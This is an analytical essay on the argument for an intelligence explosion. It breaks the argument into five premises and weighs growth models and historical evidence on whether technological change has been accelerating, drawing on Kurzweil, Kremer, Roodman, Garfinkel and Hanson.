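# From accelerating technology to general AI and superintelligence: the argument for an intelligence explosion

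## The argument and its five premises

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that years of progress take months or less. Some forecasters treat it as one stage in a much longer acceleration. They think technological change has been speeding up for a very long time, and that general AI (a system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can do) will keep it speeding up after the present causes have run out. They expect general AI to then build a superintelligence, a system far beyond the best human minds, which will increase the pace again.

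The argument for an intelligence explosion draws on older ideas. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended long curves of technological progress into the future, and the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. AI companies have since begun to use AI systems for much of their own research and development (R&D), so researchers can now try to measure what earlier writers could only imagine. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, judge on preliminary and sometimes mixed evidence that an explosion could happen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI researchers as divided over the timing, the risks and whether an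 explosion is possible at all.

The full argument has five premises:

1. The acceleration premise: the rate of technological change has itself been rising over the long run.
2. The continuation premise: that rise will go on, even when its present causes are exhausted.
3. The next-driver premise: general AI will be the cause of the next stage of the rise.
4. The feedback premise: general AI will improve AI, and the improvements will compound until they reach superintelligence.
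5. The technology premise: superintelligence will speed up technology in general, and not only AI.

If all five premises are true, technological change will accelerate through at least two more stages, the first driven by general AI and the second by superintelligence.

An argument with several plausible premises can be much less plausible than any one of them. A forecaster who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones are true, should give all five together only about 33%. At 95% for each, the figure is 77%. These are the chances that the whole argument is sound, but its conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Google DeepMind, describes four routes from general AI to superintelligence: AI that improves AI, larger models trained with more computing power, new kinds of algorithm,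 and large collectives of AI systems that achieve together what no single one could. Any of the last three might produce superintelligence even if the feedback premise were false.

### What the terms mean

General AI (AGI) has no agreed threshold. Genewein and colleagues place it at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes testing for these with the kinds of cognitive tests people take. Breadth is the hard part under either definition. Current models already beat people at many tasks but fail at others, so the first system to qualify as general will already be far above human level in some respects.

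A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. AlphaGo does not qualify, because it is superhuman only at the board game Go. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that merely matched human experts in every field would fall somewhere between their general AI and their superintelligence. The feedback premise is bolder under some definitions of general AI and superintelligence than others, because going from a median person to something better than a whole research field takes much more improvement than going from a good expert to something better than any individual.

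Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help make better AI systems, whatever share of the work they do. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term this broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found usage so inconsistent that they built their analysis around a different term. They note that some people apply the phrase to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could cover almost every technology in human history, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated the process. In Ord's sense, recursive self-improvement is already happening, but that alone is not evidence that an explosion will follow.

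"Intelligence explosion" is the term most likely to mislead, because careful authors mean quite different things by it. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, set no threshold of speed and require only that a feedback loop, in which AI improves AI, makes progress fast. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says an explosion occurs when cognitive effort spent on improving cognition raises the returns on further effort of the same kind.

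If AI progress sped up to ten times today's pace and then levelled off at some physical limit, three years' worth of progress at today's pace would take less than four months. Most people, including Chan and colleagues, would call that an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues would not, because nothing went to infinity. An economist who denies that there will be an intelligence explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' sense may still expect the most disruptive few years in the history of technology. The plain sense, years of progress in months or less, is the one that matters for the five premises.

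Cunningham and colleagues focus mainly on what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, computing power or any other outside input. Chan and colleagues regard this as necessary for an explosion driven by software alone. Davidson and colleagues would still use the word explosion if replacing human researchers with AI made progress much faster in one jump and the pace then held steady. The central question is whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and there is a standard piece of mathematics for analysing it.

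### Three shapes of growth

The usual model is a single equation:

rate of change of A = k × A^p

A is the quantity that grows, k sets the overall speed, and p, the growth exponent, determines the shape of the curve. (Ord writes the exponent as r, which Chan and colleagues use for the returns to research effort.) The effect of p is easiest to see in successive doublings of A. Each doubling requires twice as large an increase in A as the one before, and A grows 2^p times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long.

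If the first doubling takes ten years, the rest follow:

| Exponent | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 10 years | 14 | 20 | 28 | 40 | about 750 years |
| p = 1 | 10 years | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 years |
| p = 1.5 | 10 years | 7 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | about 33 years |

At p = 1 growth is exponential, like money at compound interest, and every doubling takes the same time. Below 1 growth continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Above 1 the doublings speed up. With p = 1.5, for example, each takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes 10 years, the infinite series 10 + 7 + 5 + 3.5 + ... adds up to about 34 years, by which time A has doubled infinitely many times. Mathematicians call such a point a finite-time singularity.

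Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models believes that the infinity will arrive. Some practical or physical limit will slow the growth before then, and the curve will probably bend into an S. The claim worth arguing about is that an exponent above 1 might describe a real process for a while, and that capability could grow enormously in that time. In the example, ten doublings multiply A about a thousandfold with a year still to go before the singularity. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without any singularity. If the rate of change is A × log A, then A eventually exceeds every exponential but remains finite at every date.

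Chan and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to AI software, assuming that AI systems do all of the research and that nothing else limits them. Their central estimates imply an exponent of about 1.39, which means each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months. The estimates behind the 1.39 are uncertain enough that the exponent could be below 1, in which case each doubling would take longer than the one before.

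Near p = 1 the three shapes are also hard to tell apart early on. In the ten-year example, the first three doublings take about 32 years with an exponent of 0.9 and 28 years with 1.1. Growth with the higher exponent eventually reaches a singularity, while with the lower one each doubling takes longer than the last, but noisy data from three doublings would hardly distinguish the two. Genewein and colleagues make the related point that when forces accelerating and decelerating AI progress act at the same time, the difference between them decides the long-run outcome and is hardest to measure at the start.

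The equation also shows that the word "accelerating" is ambiguous. In the p = 0.5 case, if A starts at 1, it gains about 0.10 units a year during the first doubling, 0.14 during the second and 0.20 during the third. Growth measured in units per year is speeding up, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. Someone who says that change is faster today than a century ago may mean only this. The acceleration premise is more interesting, and more useful to the rest of the argument, if it means that the proportional rate has risen, so that doublings have become shorter. That requires either an exponent above 1 or something outside the equation that boosts growth.

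A stands for different things in different models. In a model of history, it may be the world's stock of technology or its economic output. In a model of AI research, it is the capability of AI systems or the efficiency of their software. An exponent estimated for ten thousand years of economic history is therefore not an estimate for a decade of AI research, even if the two equations look alike.

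### Two arguments joined together

The first three premises form an argument from a trend. Technological change has sped up before, with different causes at different times, so it will probably speed up again, and general AI is the most likely next cause. The evidence for this argument is historical. The last two premises form an argument from a mechanism: smarter systems are better at building smarter systems and at inventing other things. The evidence for this one has to come from AI laboratories and from studies of how research effort turns into results. General AI connects the two arguments, as the next cause of acceleration in the first and the start of a loop of systems building smarter systems in the second.

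In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained that people had begun combining several theses under the word "singularity". He sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself and therefore accelerates, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict the dates of future inventions, including AI. The Intelligence Explosion school, to which Good and Yudkowsky belong, holds that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so if technology can make minds smarter than any human mind, those minds can improve technology further. Its strong claim is that each improvement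 then leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process rises rapidly to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. The third school, the Event Horizon, goes back to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than new gadgets ever could. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future without being as smart as the minds in it.

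Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example was a forecaster who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong intelligence-explosion claim is right, progress by then will run at the speed of transistors, and the old curve will no longer predict it. The continuation and feedback premises conflict in the same way if the first is read as "the historical curve will hold" and the second as "AI will break away from every earlier curve." The five premises are consistent only if the continuation premise claims just that the pace will keep rising, by an amount and on a schedule that history does not determine.

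Either argument can also be true without the other. Suppose that general AI speeds up research in every field, as a vast new supply of scientists would. Medicine, materials and energy all advance faster, and AI keeps the long trend going. But improvements to AI itself become harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows, the exponent for AI stays below 1, and progress towards superintelligence becomes very slow. The trend argument would then be right, but the mechanism would have failed. Cunningham and colleagues stress that diminishing returns or a missing input could produce this result even after AI can do all of the research.

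If historians showed that technological change had been steady for centuries, or had slowed since 1970, Good's reasoning would be unaffected, because it concerns only what a sufficiently capable machine could do. An intelligence explosion could begin even if technology had never accelerated before.

The mechanism could produce better AI without making technology as a whole advance much faster. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI might not accelerate technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems might improve quickly at AI research without improving as much at the broader tasks on which most of the economy depends. The loop would then run, but the technology premise would be false.

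The argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is continuity, the assumption that the old trend survives a change of driver. The acceleration premise does not depend on it, because that premise is a claim about the past that historical evidence can confirm or refute. The continuation premise depends on it completely. If earlier accelerations had separate causes that happened to follow one another, their sequence gives little reason to expect another. Forecasters usually rely on continuity for the next-driver premise too, arguing that the trend requires a new driver and that general AI is the obvious candidate. They could instead defend that premise by showing directly what general AI would do for research, but then the argument would no longer rely on its historical half.

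The second assumption, feedback, is that better AI produces still better AI fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of further improvement. In the growth equation, this means that the exponent for AI is above 1 and stays there long enough to matter. The feedback premise adds a claim about how far the process goes before it stops. The technology premise depends on feedback only indirectly, for its supply of superintelligence. It also requires that thinking be what limits technological progress, which may not be true in fields where the slow part is growing a crop, running a clinical trial or building a factory.

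## Whether technological change has been accelerating

Technology has no natural unit, so anyone testing whether technological change has been accelerating has to measure something else and argue that it changes with technology. Forecasters have mostly used the dates of great inventions, the price of computation, and the size of the world's population and economy. These records cover anything from a century to billions of years, and they do not all show the same pattern of growth.

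### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claims that technological change is faster than exponential because the rate of exponential growth is itself growing. His best-known evidence is a chart of events from the origin of life to the personal computer. He plotted the number of years between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened, using logarithmic axes, where each step is a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink from a billion years or more to little more than a decade.

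Kurzweil could have picked events that suited the line, so he also used other people's lists. The physicist Theodore Modis had collected about fifteen lists, from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and merged them into 28 milestones. The gaps between these milestones shrink in much the same way. But Modis concluded from them that the rate of change was close to its peak and would soon fall.

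All fifteen lists could share a bias, though, because people remember recent events in much finer detail than distant ones. That alone can produce the straight line. If equally important inventions have always arrived at a steady rate, and an invention's chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age, a list will contain as many events from 1,000 to 500 years ago as from 500 to 250 or from 100 to 50. The typical gap between events then halves each time their age halves, which gives a straight line on Kurzweil's axes even though invention has not accelerated. The chart also has a built-in slope, because the gap after an event cannot be longer than the time since that event.

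An early example shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, credits François Meyer with perhaps the first law of historical acceleration, published in 1947. Meyer's evidence from human history was four upswings in development, dated to 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, which looks like rapid acceleration. But each gap also covers between 61% and 77% of the time from its first date to 1947. A list shaped by fading memory would show much the same pattern, and the events on a list compiled in 1100 would have clustered towards 1100.

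In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess accepts that Moore's law describes computer chips but objects to applying such curves to history as a whole. He calculates that, if the trend continued, within about 27 years as much technological change as occurred in the whole twentieth century would take roughly eight hours. This is a good reason to distrust the extrapolation, but a weaker objection to the claim that change has accelerated so far, since a process can speed up for a long time and then stop.

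Forgetting cannot fully explain the apparent acceleration either. Archaeologists have found long ages in which people made much the same stone tools, and they would not have missed inventions as important as the steam engine. The lists are decent evidence that change is far faster now than in the Stone Age. They give little support to any particular curve, because whoever draws up a list decides what counts as one event.

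### The price of computation

Progress in computing can be measured properly, in calculations per second per dollar. In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) describes plotting 49 well-known machines from the past century on this measure. He found that the improvement began well before integrated circuits, the technology Moore's law describes. They were the fifth technology in the series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. By Kurzweil's estimate, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Because the doubling time shrank, growth was faster than exponential.

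The economist William Nordhaus built a longer series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), beginning with people who calculated by hand in the nineteenth century. He estimated that performance had since improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison. He also found that progress was slow until around the Second World War, then abruptly became very fast. His series looks more like two lines meeting at a corner than the smooth upward curve suggested by Kurzweil's machines.

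In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), Béla Nagy and colleagues ran statistical tests on six data series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant exponential growth rate in all six series, but could not reject growth with shortening doubling times in any of them. This is the best statistical evidence of acceleration in any group of technologies. It does not settle whether the acceleration was gradual, because a series that grows slowly until 1940 and quickly afterwards will also fail a test for one constant rate.

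The doubling time has not kept shrinking. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) examined 470 graphics processors, the type of chip used for most AI work, released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or about every two years for the models popular in AI research. This measure differs from Kurzweil's, and it leaves out the large gains AI chips have made by calculating with less precision. Even so, a doubling time of two years or more is hard to reconcile with one that had supposedly fallen to one year by 2001. Growth in computing power per dollar accelerated over the twentieth century as a whole, but more recent growth looks no faster than exponential.

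Computing is also unusual, and people study it because it has improved so much. In a debate about long-run growth on the Effective Altruism Forum, participants pointed to studies of other industries, including one in which the prices of certain chemicals followed exponential trends for more than 30 years. They disagreed about whether many such trends were S-curves that eventually flatten. None claimed that the typical technology improves at an ever-increasing percentage rate.

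### More people, more ideas

World population is a broader measure, and nobody has to decide which inventions were important. Its connection with technology comes from the economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. His model is a loop with four steps, which can be written with A for the level of technology and N for the number of people:

1. More people have more ideas. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention at once without using it up. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to population: growth rate of A = g × N, where g is a constant.
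2. Better technology produces more food. Land is fixed, however, so food per person falls as the land becomes crowded: food per person = A / N^c, where c is between 0 and 1.
3. More food supports more people. Population grows until food per person is back at the subsistence level, m. At that point N = (A/m)^(1/c). If c is 0.5, a 1% improvement in technology feeds about 2% more people.
4. The extra people have more ideas. Since N grows 1/c times as fast as A, the growth rate of N = (g/c) × N.

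In the last equation, the rate of change of population is proportional to N², so the growth exponent p is 2 and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Growth accelerates because there are more people to make discoveries, and because one person's discovery can help all of them. The model does not assume that individuals have better ideas over time.

Step 3 also makes population a measure of technology. If living standards always return to subsistence, the only lasting effect of better technology is a larger population. This assumption is a fair approximation for most of history but a bad one for the last two centuries, when living standards have risen enormously.

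Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, tabulates Kremer's population estimates for the earlier periods, and DeLong (1998) gives figures up to the end of the twentieth century. The doubling times follow from these by simple arithmetic:

| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 to 10,000 BCE | 3.3 to 4 | about 58,000 years |
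| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 15,500 |
| 5000 to 1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 1,200 |
| 1000 BCE to 1 CE | 50 to 170 | 570 |
| 1 to 1000 CE | 170 to 265 | 1,560 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 to 425 | 730 |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 to 720 | 330 |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 140 |
| 1850 to 1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 94 |
| 1950 to 1998 | 2,500 to 6,000 | 38 |

Doubling times fall from tens of thousands of years to a few decades, with the large exception that growth was slower in the first millennium CE than in the millennium before. Kremer tested the relationship by regressing the growth rate of population on its level. According to Roodman, Kremer's estimates correspond to a growth exponent of 2.0 in one version and 2.2 in another, close to what the model predicts.

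Kremer also looked for a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas split the human population into groups that had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. Eurasia and Africa formed the largest connected area, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger areas, and it broadly did. By 1500 the Old World had ocean-going ships and firearms, the Americas had cities and agriculture, and Australians and Tasmanians lived by hunting and gathering, the Tasmanians with a simpler set of tools. Flinders Island's inhabitants had died out. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes Kremer's conclusion that these facts are hard to reconcile with models in which technological change does not depend on population.

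The comparison has only five cases, and the larger areas had other advantages, such as more species of plants and animals to domesticate. It supports the first step of the loop, that more people produce more technology, better than it supports an exponent of 2. Roodman considered testing his model independently on separate regional histories, but found the records for the Americas too short and uncertain. Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that analysing it alone changes little.

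### One curve for twelve thousand years

Roodman applied the same idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. For the distant past, he multiplied population by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. From 1 CE on, he relied mainly on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. The series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

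His equation can be written informally as:

growth rate of output = s × (output)^B + δ + random shock

Here s is a constant, δ accounts for depreciation, and B is the growth exponent minus 1, so growth is faster than exponential when B is above 0.

The random shocks are Roodman's main technical contribution. Kremer had treated each period's departure from the curve as a separate error. In Roodman's model, a shock affects everything that follows. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, for example, every later invention starts from a lower base. The model therefore produces a range of possible histories, and Roodman could ask where actual history fell within it.

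He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which makes the growth exponent 1.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%. This acceleration is slower than Kremer's but still enough for a finite-time singularity. The median date at which simulated output becomes infinite is 2047. Under the fitted model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

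Roodman considers the infinity impossible because it violates the laws of physics. He suggests reading it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than economists usually assume and could speed up greatly or collapse. The predicted date also changes with the data. Including three very early estimates and annual figures since 1950 gives 2060. When the data end in 2000, his own series gives 2031 and DeLong's gives 2022, which has passed without an explosion. Because these dates are medians, one missed date does not refute the model, but it is a reason not to rely much on any of them.

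Roodman's curve fits the broad course of history well. In simulations that start from the figure for 10,000 BCE, actual output stays largely between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Roodman also compared each observation with the model's prediction from the previous one. Growth was above the central prediction in the data for 1820, 1870 and 1913, and further above it each time, so the Industrial Revolution was more abrupt than the curve. From 1960 onwards, the observations fall steadily lower in the predicted range because growth did not speed up as much as the model predicts. Both departures became more pronounced when he refitted the model for each prediction using only earlier data.

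The model also fits total output better than living standards. Roodman tried it on output per person for the world and for France, which he used as a stand-in for the most advanced economy. In both cases, a typical simulation exploded before 6600 BCE. Until recent centuries, most of the growth in total output came from population growth, so the acceleration in output over twelve thousand years largely reflects faster population growth.

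### How much anyone knows about the ancient world

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the ancient figures and found most of them extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Other datasets are less independent than they seem. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, explains that Maddison's figures before 1500 rely heavily on the same population atlas that Kremer used. Roodman, who also used the atlas, notes that published estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but adds that authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

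The table above shows how much can depend on a single population estimate. If the 170 million figure for 1 CE is 1.5 times too high, and the true population was about 113 million, the doubling time is about 850 years before that date and about 810 years after it. The slowdown in the first millennium disappears, and growth looks like it accelerated smoothly. If the true figure was 255 million, population hardly grew for the next thousand years. One database that Roodman used gives the population estimate for 1 CE an uncertainty of plus or minus 75%.

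Roodman tested his result against errors in the data. He shifted the whole series down and then up, changing the oldest figures by a factor of about 2.7 and modern ones hardly at all, and the median date only moved between 2043 and 2050. This test covers the possibility that the ancient estimates are all too high or all too low, but not that one is too high and another too low, which is the kind of error that creates or hides an acceleration between two dates.

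Garfinkel's other objection would apply even if the data were perfect. Growth rates rose around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. They may instead have jumped once, from a low premodern level to a high modern one. It is hard to distinguish the two with a regression over the whole period, because a world with no growth until 1700 and a steady 2% afterwards would also give a B above zero. When Garfinkel used population data only up to 1700, his confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That interval includes zero, which corresponds to plain exponential growth, and its upper end is close to the exponent that Roodman found for population using the full record.

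Garfinkel finds separate eras plausible because growth had different sources in each. Foraging societies could accumulate little capital. Farmers grew richer by clearing land and spreading better crops and animals. Industrial economies have drawn on fossil fuels and organised research. He also considers archaeological studies that estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. Many show a burst of population growth concentrated in a few thousand years, which researchers often link to the arrival of intensive agriculture. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that this evidence is useless for choosing between the two views.

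In his reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data but not the conclusion. He argued that if the ancient numbers are useless, they cannot be evidence against a smooth acceleration either. A model of history with three separate growth rates, the version closest to the growth modes in Hanson (2000), has more adjustable parameters than Roodman's curve and so should fit better, but it fits the period since 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that those centuries could be one long transition, complicated by a unique event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which helped feed a larger population in the Old World.

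Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's model, when any value above zero is enough for acceleration. He also defended Kremer's statistics, since Kremer had checked whether his errors behaved like random noise. But he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and thought it quite possible that all the episodes are over. Garfinkel ended up rating the two stories as at least comparably plausible. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, which seems about right.

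The acceleration premise does not depend much on this dispute, because one smooth curve and a few sudden jumps both imply that growth is much faster now than it was in the ancient world. The population table supports the same conclusion without curve-fitting. Even if the estimate for 10,000 BCE were wrong by a factor of ten, population could not have been doubling every few decades since then, because 12,000 years of that would have produced many times more people than the Earth could hold. The data are too poor to show whether growth sped up smoothly or in jumps.

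### The last two centuries

The modern record is much better, and it shows almost no acceleration at the technological frontier. Poor countries can grow very quickly by adopting existing technology, so it is more useful to look at economies that have stayed near the frontier throughout. According to Roodman, output per person in the United States has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. At that rate, it doubles about every 41 years. Steady growth like this is the p = 1 case from the growth table.

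Total output has done worse than that, with growth falling further and further behind Roodman's curve since 1960. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so his exponent implies that the growth rate should have risen by about 46% over that period, leaving aside shocks and depreciation. Growth fell behind largely because Kremer's third step stopped holding. People used their new wealth to live better and had fewer children. The worldwide average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If output per person grew at its average rate in both decades, total growth in the United States roughly halved.

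Official statistics may miss some progress because improved and new products are hard to measure. To allow for this, DeLong multiplied output growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four. Spread evenly over the two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, which raises the modern growth rate but leaves it just as flat. Showing a hidden acceleration would require evidence that official statistics have understated growth by more each decade. Roodman left out the adjustment, arguing that products also became better and more varied before 1800 and nobody can say by how much.

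The flat period could be a temporary lull, as the first millennium CE may have been. Roodman says it is hard to rule out that the steady growth is only a century-long departure from the older trend. But calendar time understates the evidence against a lull. A participant in the debate over Garfinkel's post observed that, if acceleration is supposed to come with each doubling of the economy, a given number of flat years is stronger evidence when doublings are short. A thousand slow years in antiquity may contain less than one doubling, while two centuries of American growth at 1.7% a year contain nearly five doublings of output per person, with no clear tendency for them to get shorter.

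Computing performance per dollar rose by a factor of millions in the decades after 1945, while output per person in the richest countries kept growing at roughly its old rate. A technology can accelerate without the whole economy accelerating if it accounts for a small share of what people do or if other things hold the economy back. Research effort may have had to rise just to keep growth steady.

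DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, argues that the great rupture already happened in the long nineteenth century, and that people may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly. Roodman's residuals are consistent with the first claim, since growth exceeded his curve by the most between 1820 and 1913, but they cannot show that the nineteenth century was the last such rupture.

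The premise that technological change accelerates is well supported when comparing eras. Growth was faster under farming than under foraging, and much faster again under industry. Within the industrial era, the premise holds for some technologies, especially computing, but not for the leading economies as a whole, so forecasts that overall acceleration will continue have to rely on the longer pattern.

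## Whether the acceleration will continue, with AI as its next cause

Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for two centuries. Anyone who expects technological change to speed up again needs a reason to think the earlier acceleration will return, and another to think AI will cause it. Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson both draw the first reason from history. A population forecast from 1960 was also based on history, and the date it gave has now passed.

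### One technology after another

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, with slow progress at first, then rapid progress, then very little as the method nears its limits. He claims that a new method then takes over and the improvement continues. In 2001 he expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink the parts on flat chips by 2019 at the latest, and thought three-dimensional circuits would come next. In his account, Moore's law is one S-curve in a series, and technology keeps improving over the series as a whole.

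Critics of such forecasts often object that growth uses up resources, as when rabbits brought to Australia multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that the main resource for new technology is existing technology, which grows with use because engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. The other, he says, is variety, which inventors and changing markets keep supplying. He grants that matter and energy ultimately limit growth but does not expect anyone to approach that limit this century.

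His model of computing has two parts:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys, V, is proportional to W, the stock of knowledge about how to build computers.
2. W grows at a rate proportional to N × V, where N is total spending on computation.

If spending is constant, W grows at a rate proportional to itself, so its growth is exponential. To make the doublings speed up, Kurzweil also assumes that spending grows exponentially. The growth rate of W then rises exponentially, so W grows double-exponentially.

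He fitted a curve of this kind to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000, 10 or 11 months in 2026 and four months in 2100. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so computing power is finite at every date. Ord's A × log A equation also gives double-exponential growth. Kurzweil denied that his own forecast reached a literal infinity. He used "singularity" to mean a stretch of the curve so steep that people with today's brains would experience it as a break in history.

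The weak point of the model is N, the spending on computers, whose growth Kurzweil assumes without explaining. This spending can outgrow the rest of the economy for decades, but not once it makes up most of the economy. After that, the doubling time stops shrinking unless computers make the whole economy grow faster, which is what the forecaster was trying to show.

His claim about succession has also held up better than his claim about acceleration. Chips kept improving, but the performance per dollar of graphics processors grew only about 64-fold between 2006 and 2021. His curve, which uses a somewhat different measure, implies growth of about 26,000-fold over the same period.

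Modis, who compiled the list of 28 milestones, thought the entire history of change was itself one large S-curve. The simplest equation for an S-curve shows why this is hard to rule out:

growth rate of A = k × (1 − A/M)

M is the ceiling. When A is at 1% of M, it grows 1% more slowly than a true exponential would. At 10% of M the shortfall is 10%, which is still easy to miss in noisy data. The growth rate does not halve until A reaches half of M. A long run of good fits to an exponential is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling exists. But the ceiling also cannot be located from the early part of an S-curve, so Modis's milestone lists cannot settle the question either.

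Some S-curves also have no successor. Jet engines replaced propellers on long-distance airliners, but cruising speeds have hardly risen since the 1960s. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no faster airliner followed it. Kurzweil took his best examples from computing and communications, where successors did arrive.

A defender could answer that technology as a whole does not need a successor in every field, only one field that advances rapidly while others stall, as computing did while aviation stalled. That is a fair reply, but it supports continued progress, not faster progress. Computing advanced rapidly after 1945, but the leading economies kept growing at about their old rate.

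Kurzweil's case for continued acceleration depends on machines, or people merged with them, taking over the thinking that drives progress. He says that unenhanced people will clearly reach a point where they cannot think fast enough to keep up. In his contribution to Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), he wrote that the acceleration will continue once technology takes full control of its own progression. His premise that acceleration will continue therefore already includes a version of the premise that AI will be its next cause. Without it, his curve would flatten because the speed of human thought would limit progress.

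### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson does not fit one accelerating curve to the whole of history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), he divides the past two million years into three periods, each with its own constant growth rate. He used DeLong's estimates of world output and replaced the oldest ones with newer estimates of prehistoric population. His preferred version, from a revision of May 2000, lets one mode give way to the next either abruptly or gradually:

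| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became dominant | Growth in output before the next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | unfinished |

The economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. Hanson adds that before there were people, the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, roughly 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy did. If the next mode of growth is faster than industry by one of these three ratios, the world economy will double every 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks, respectively.

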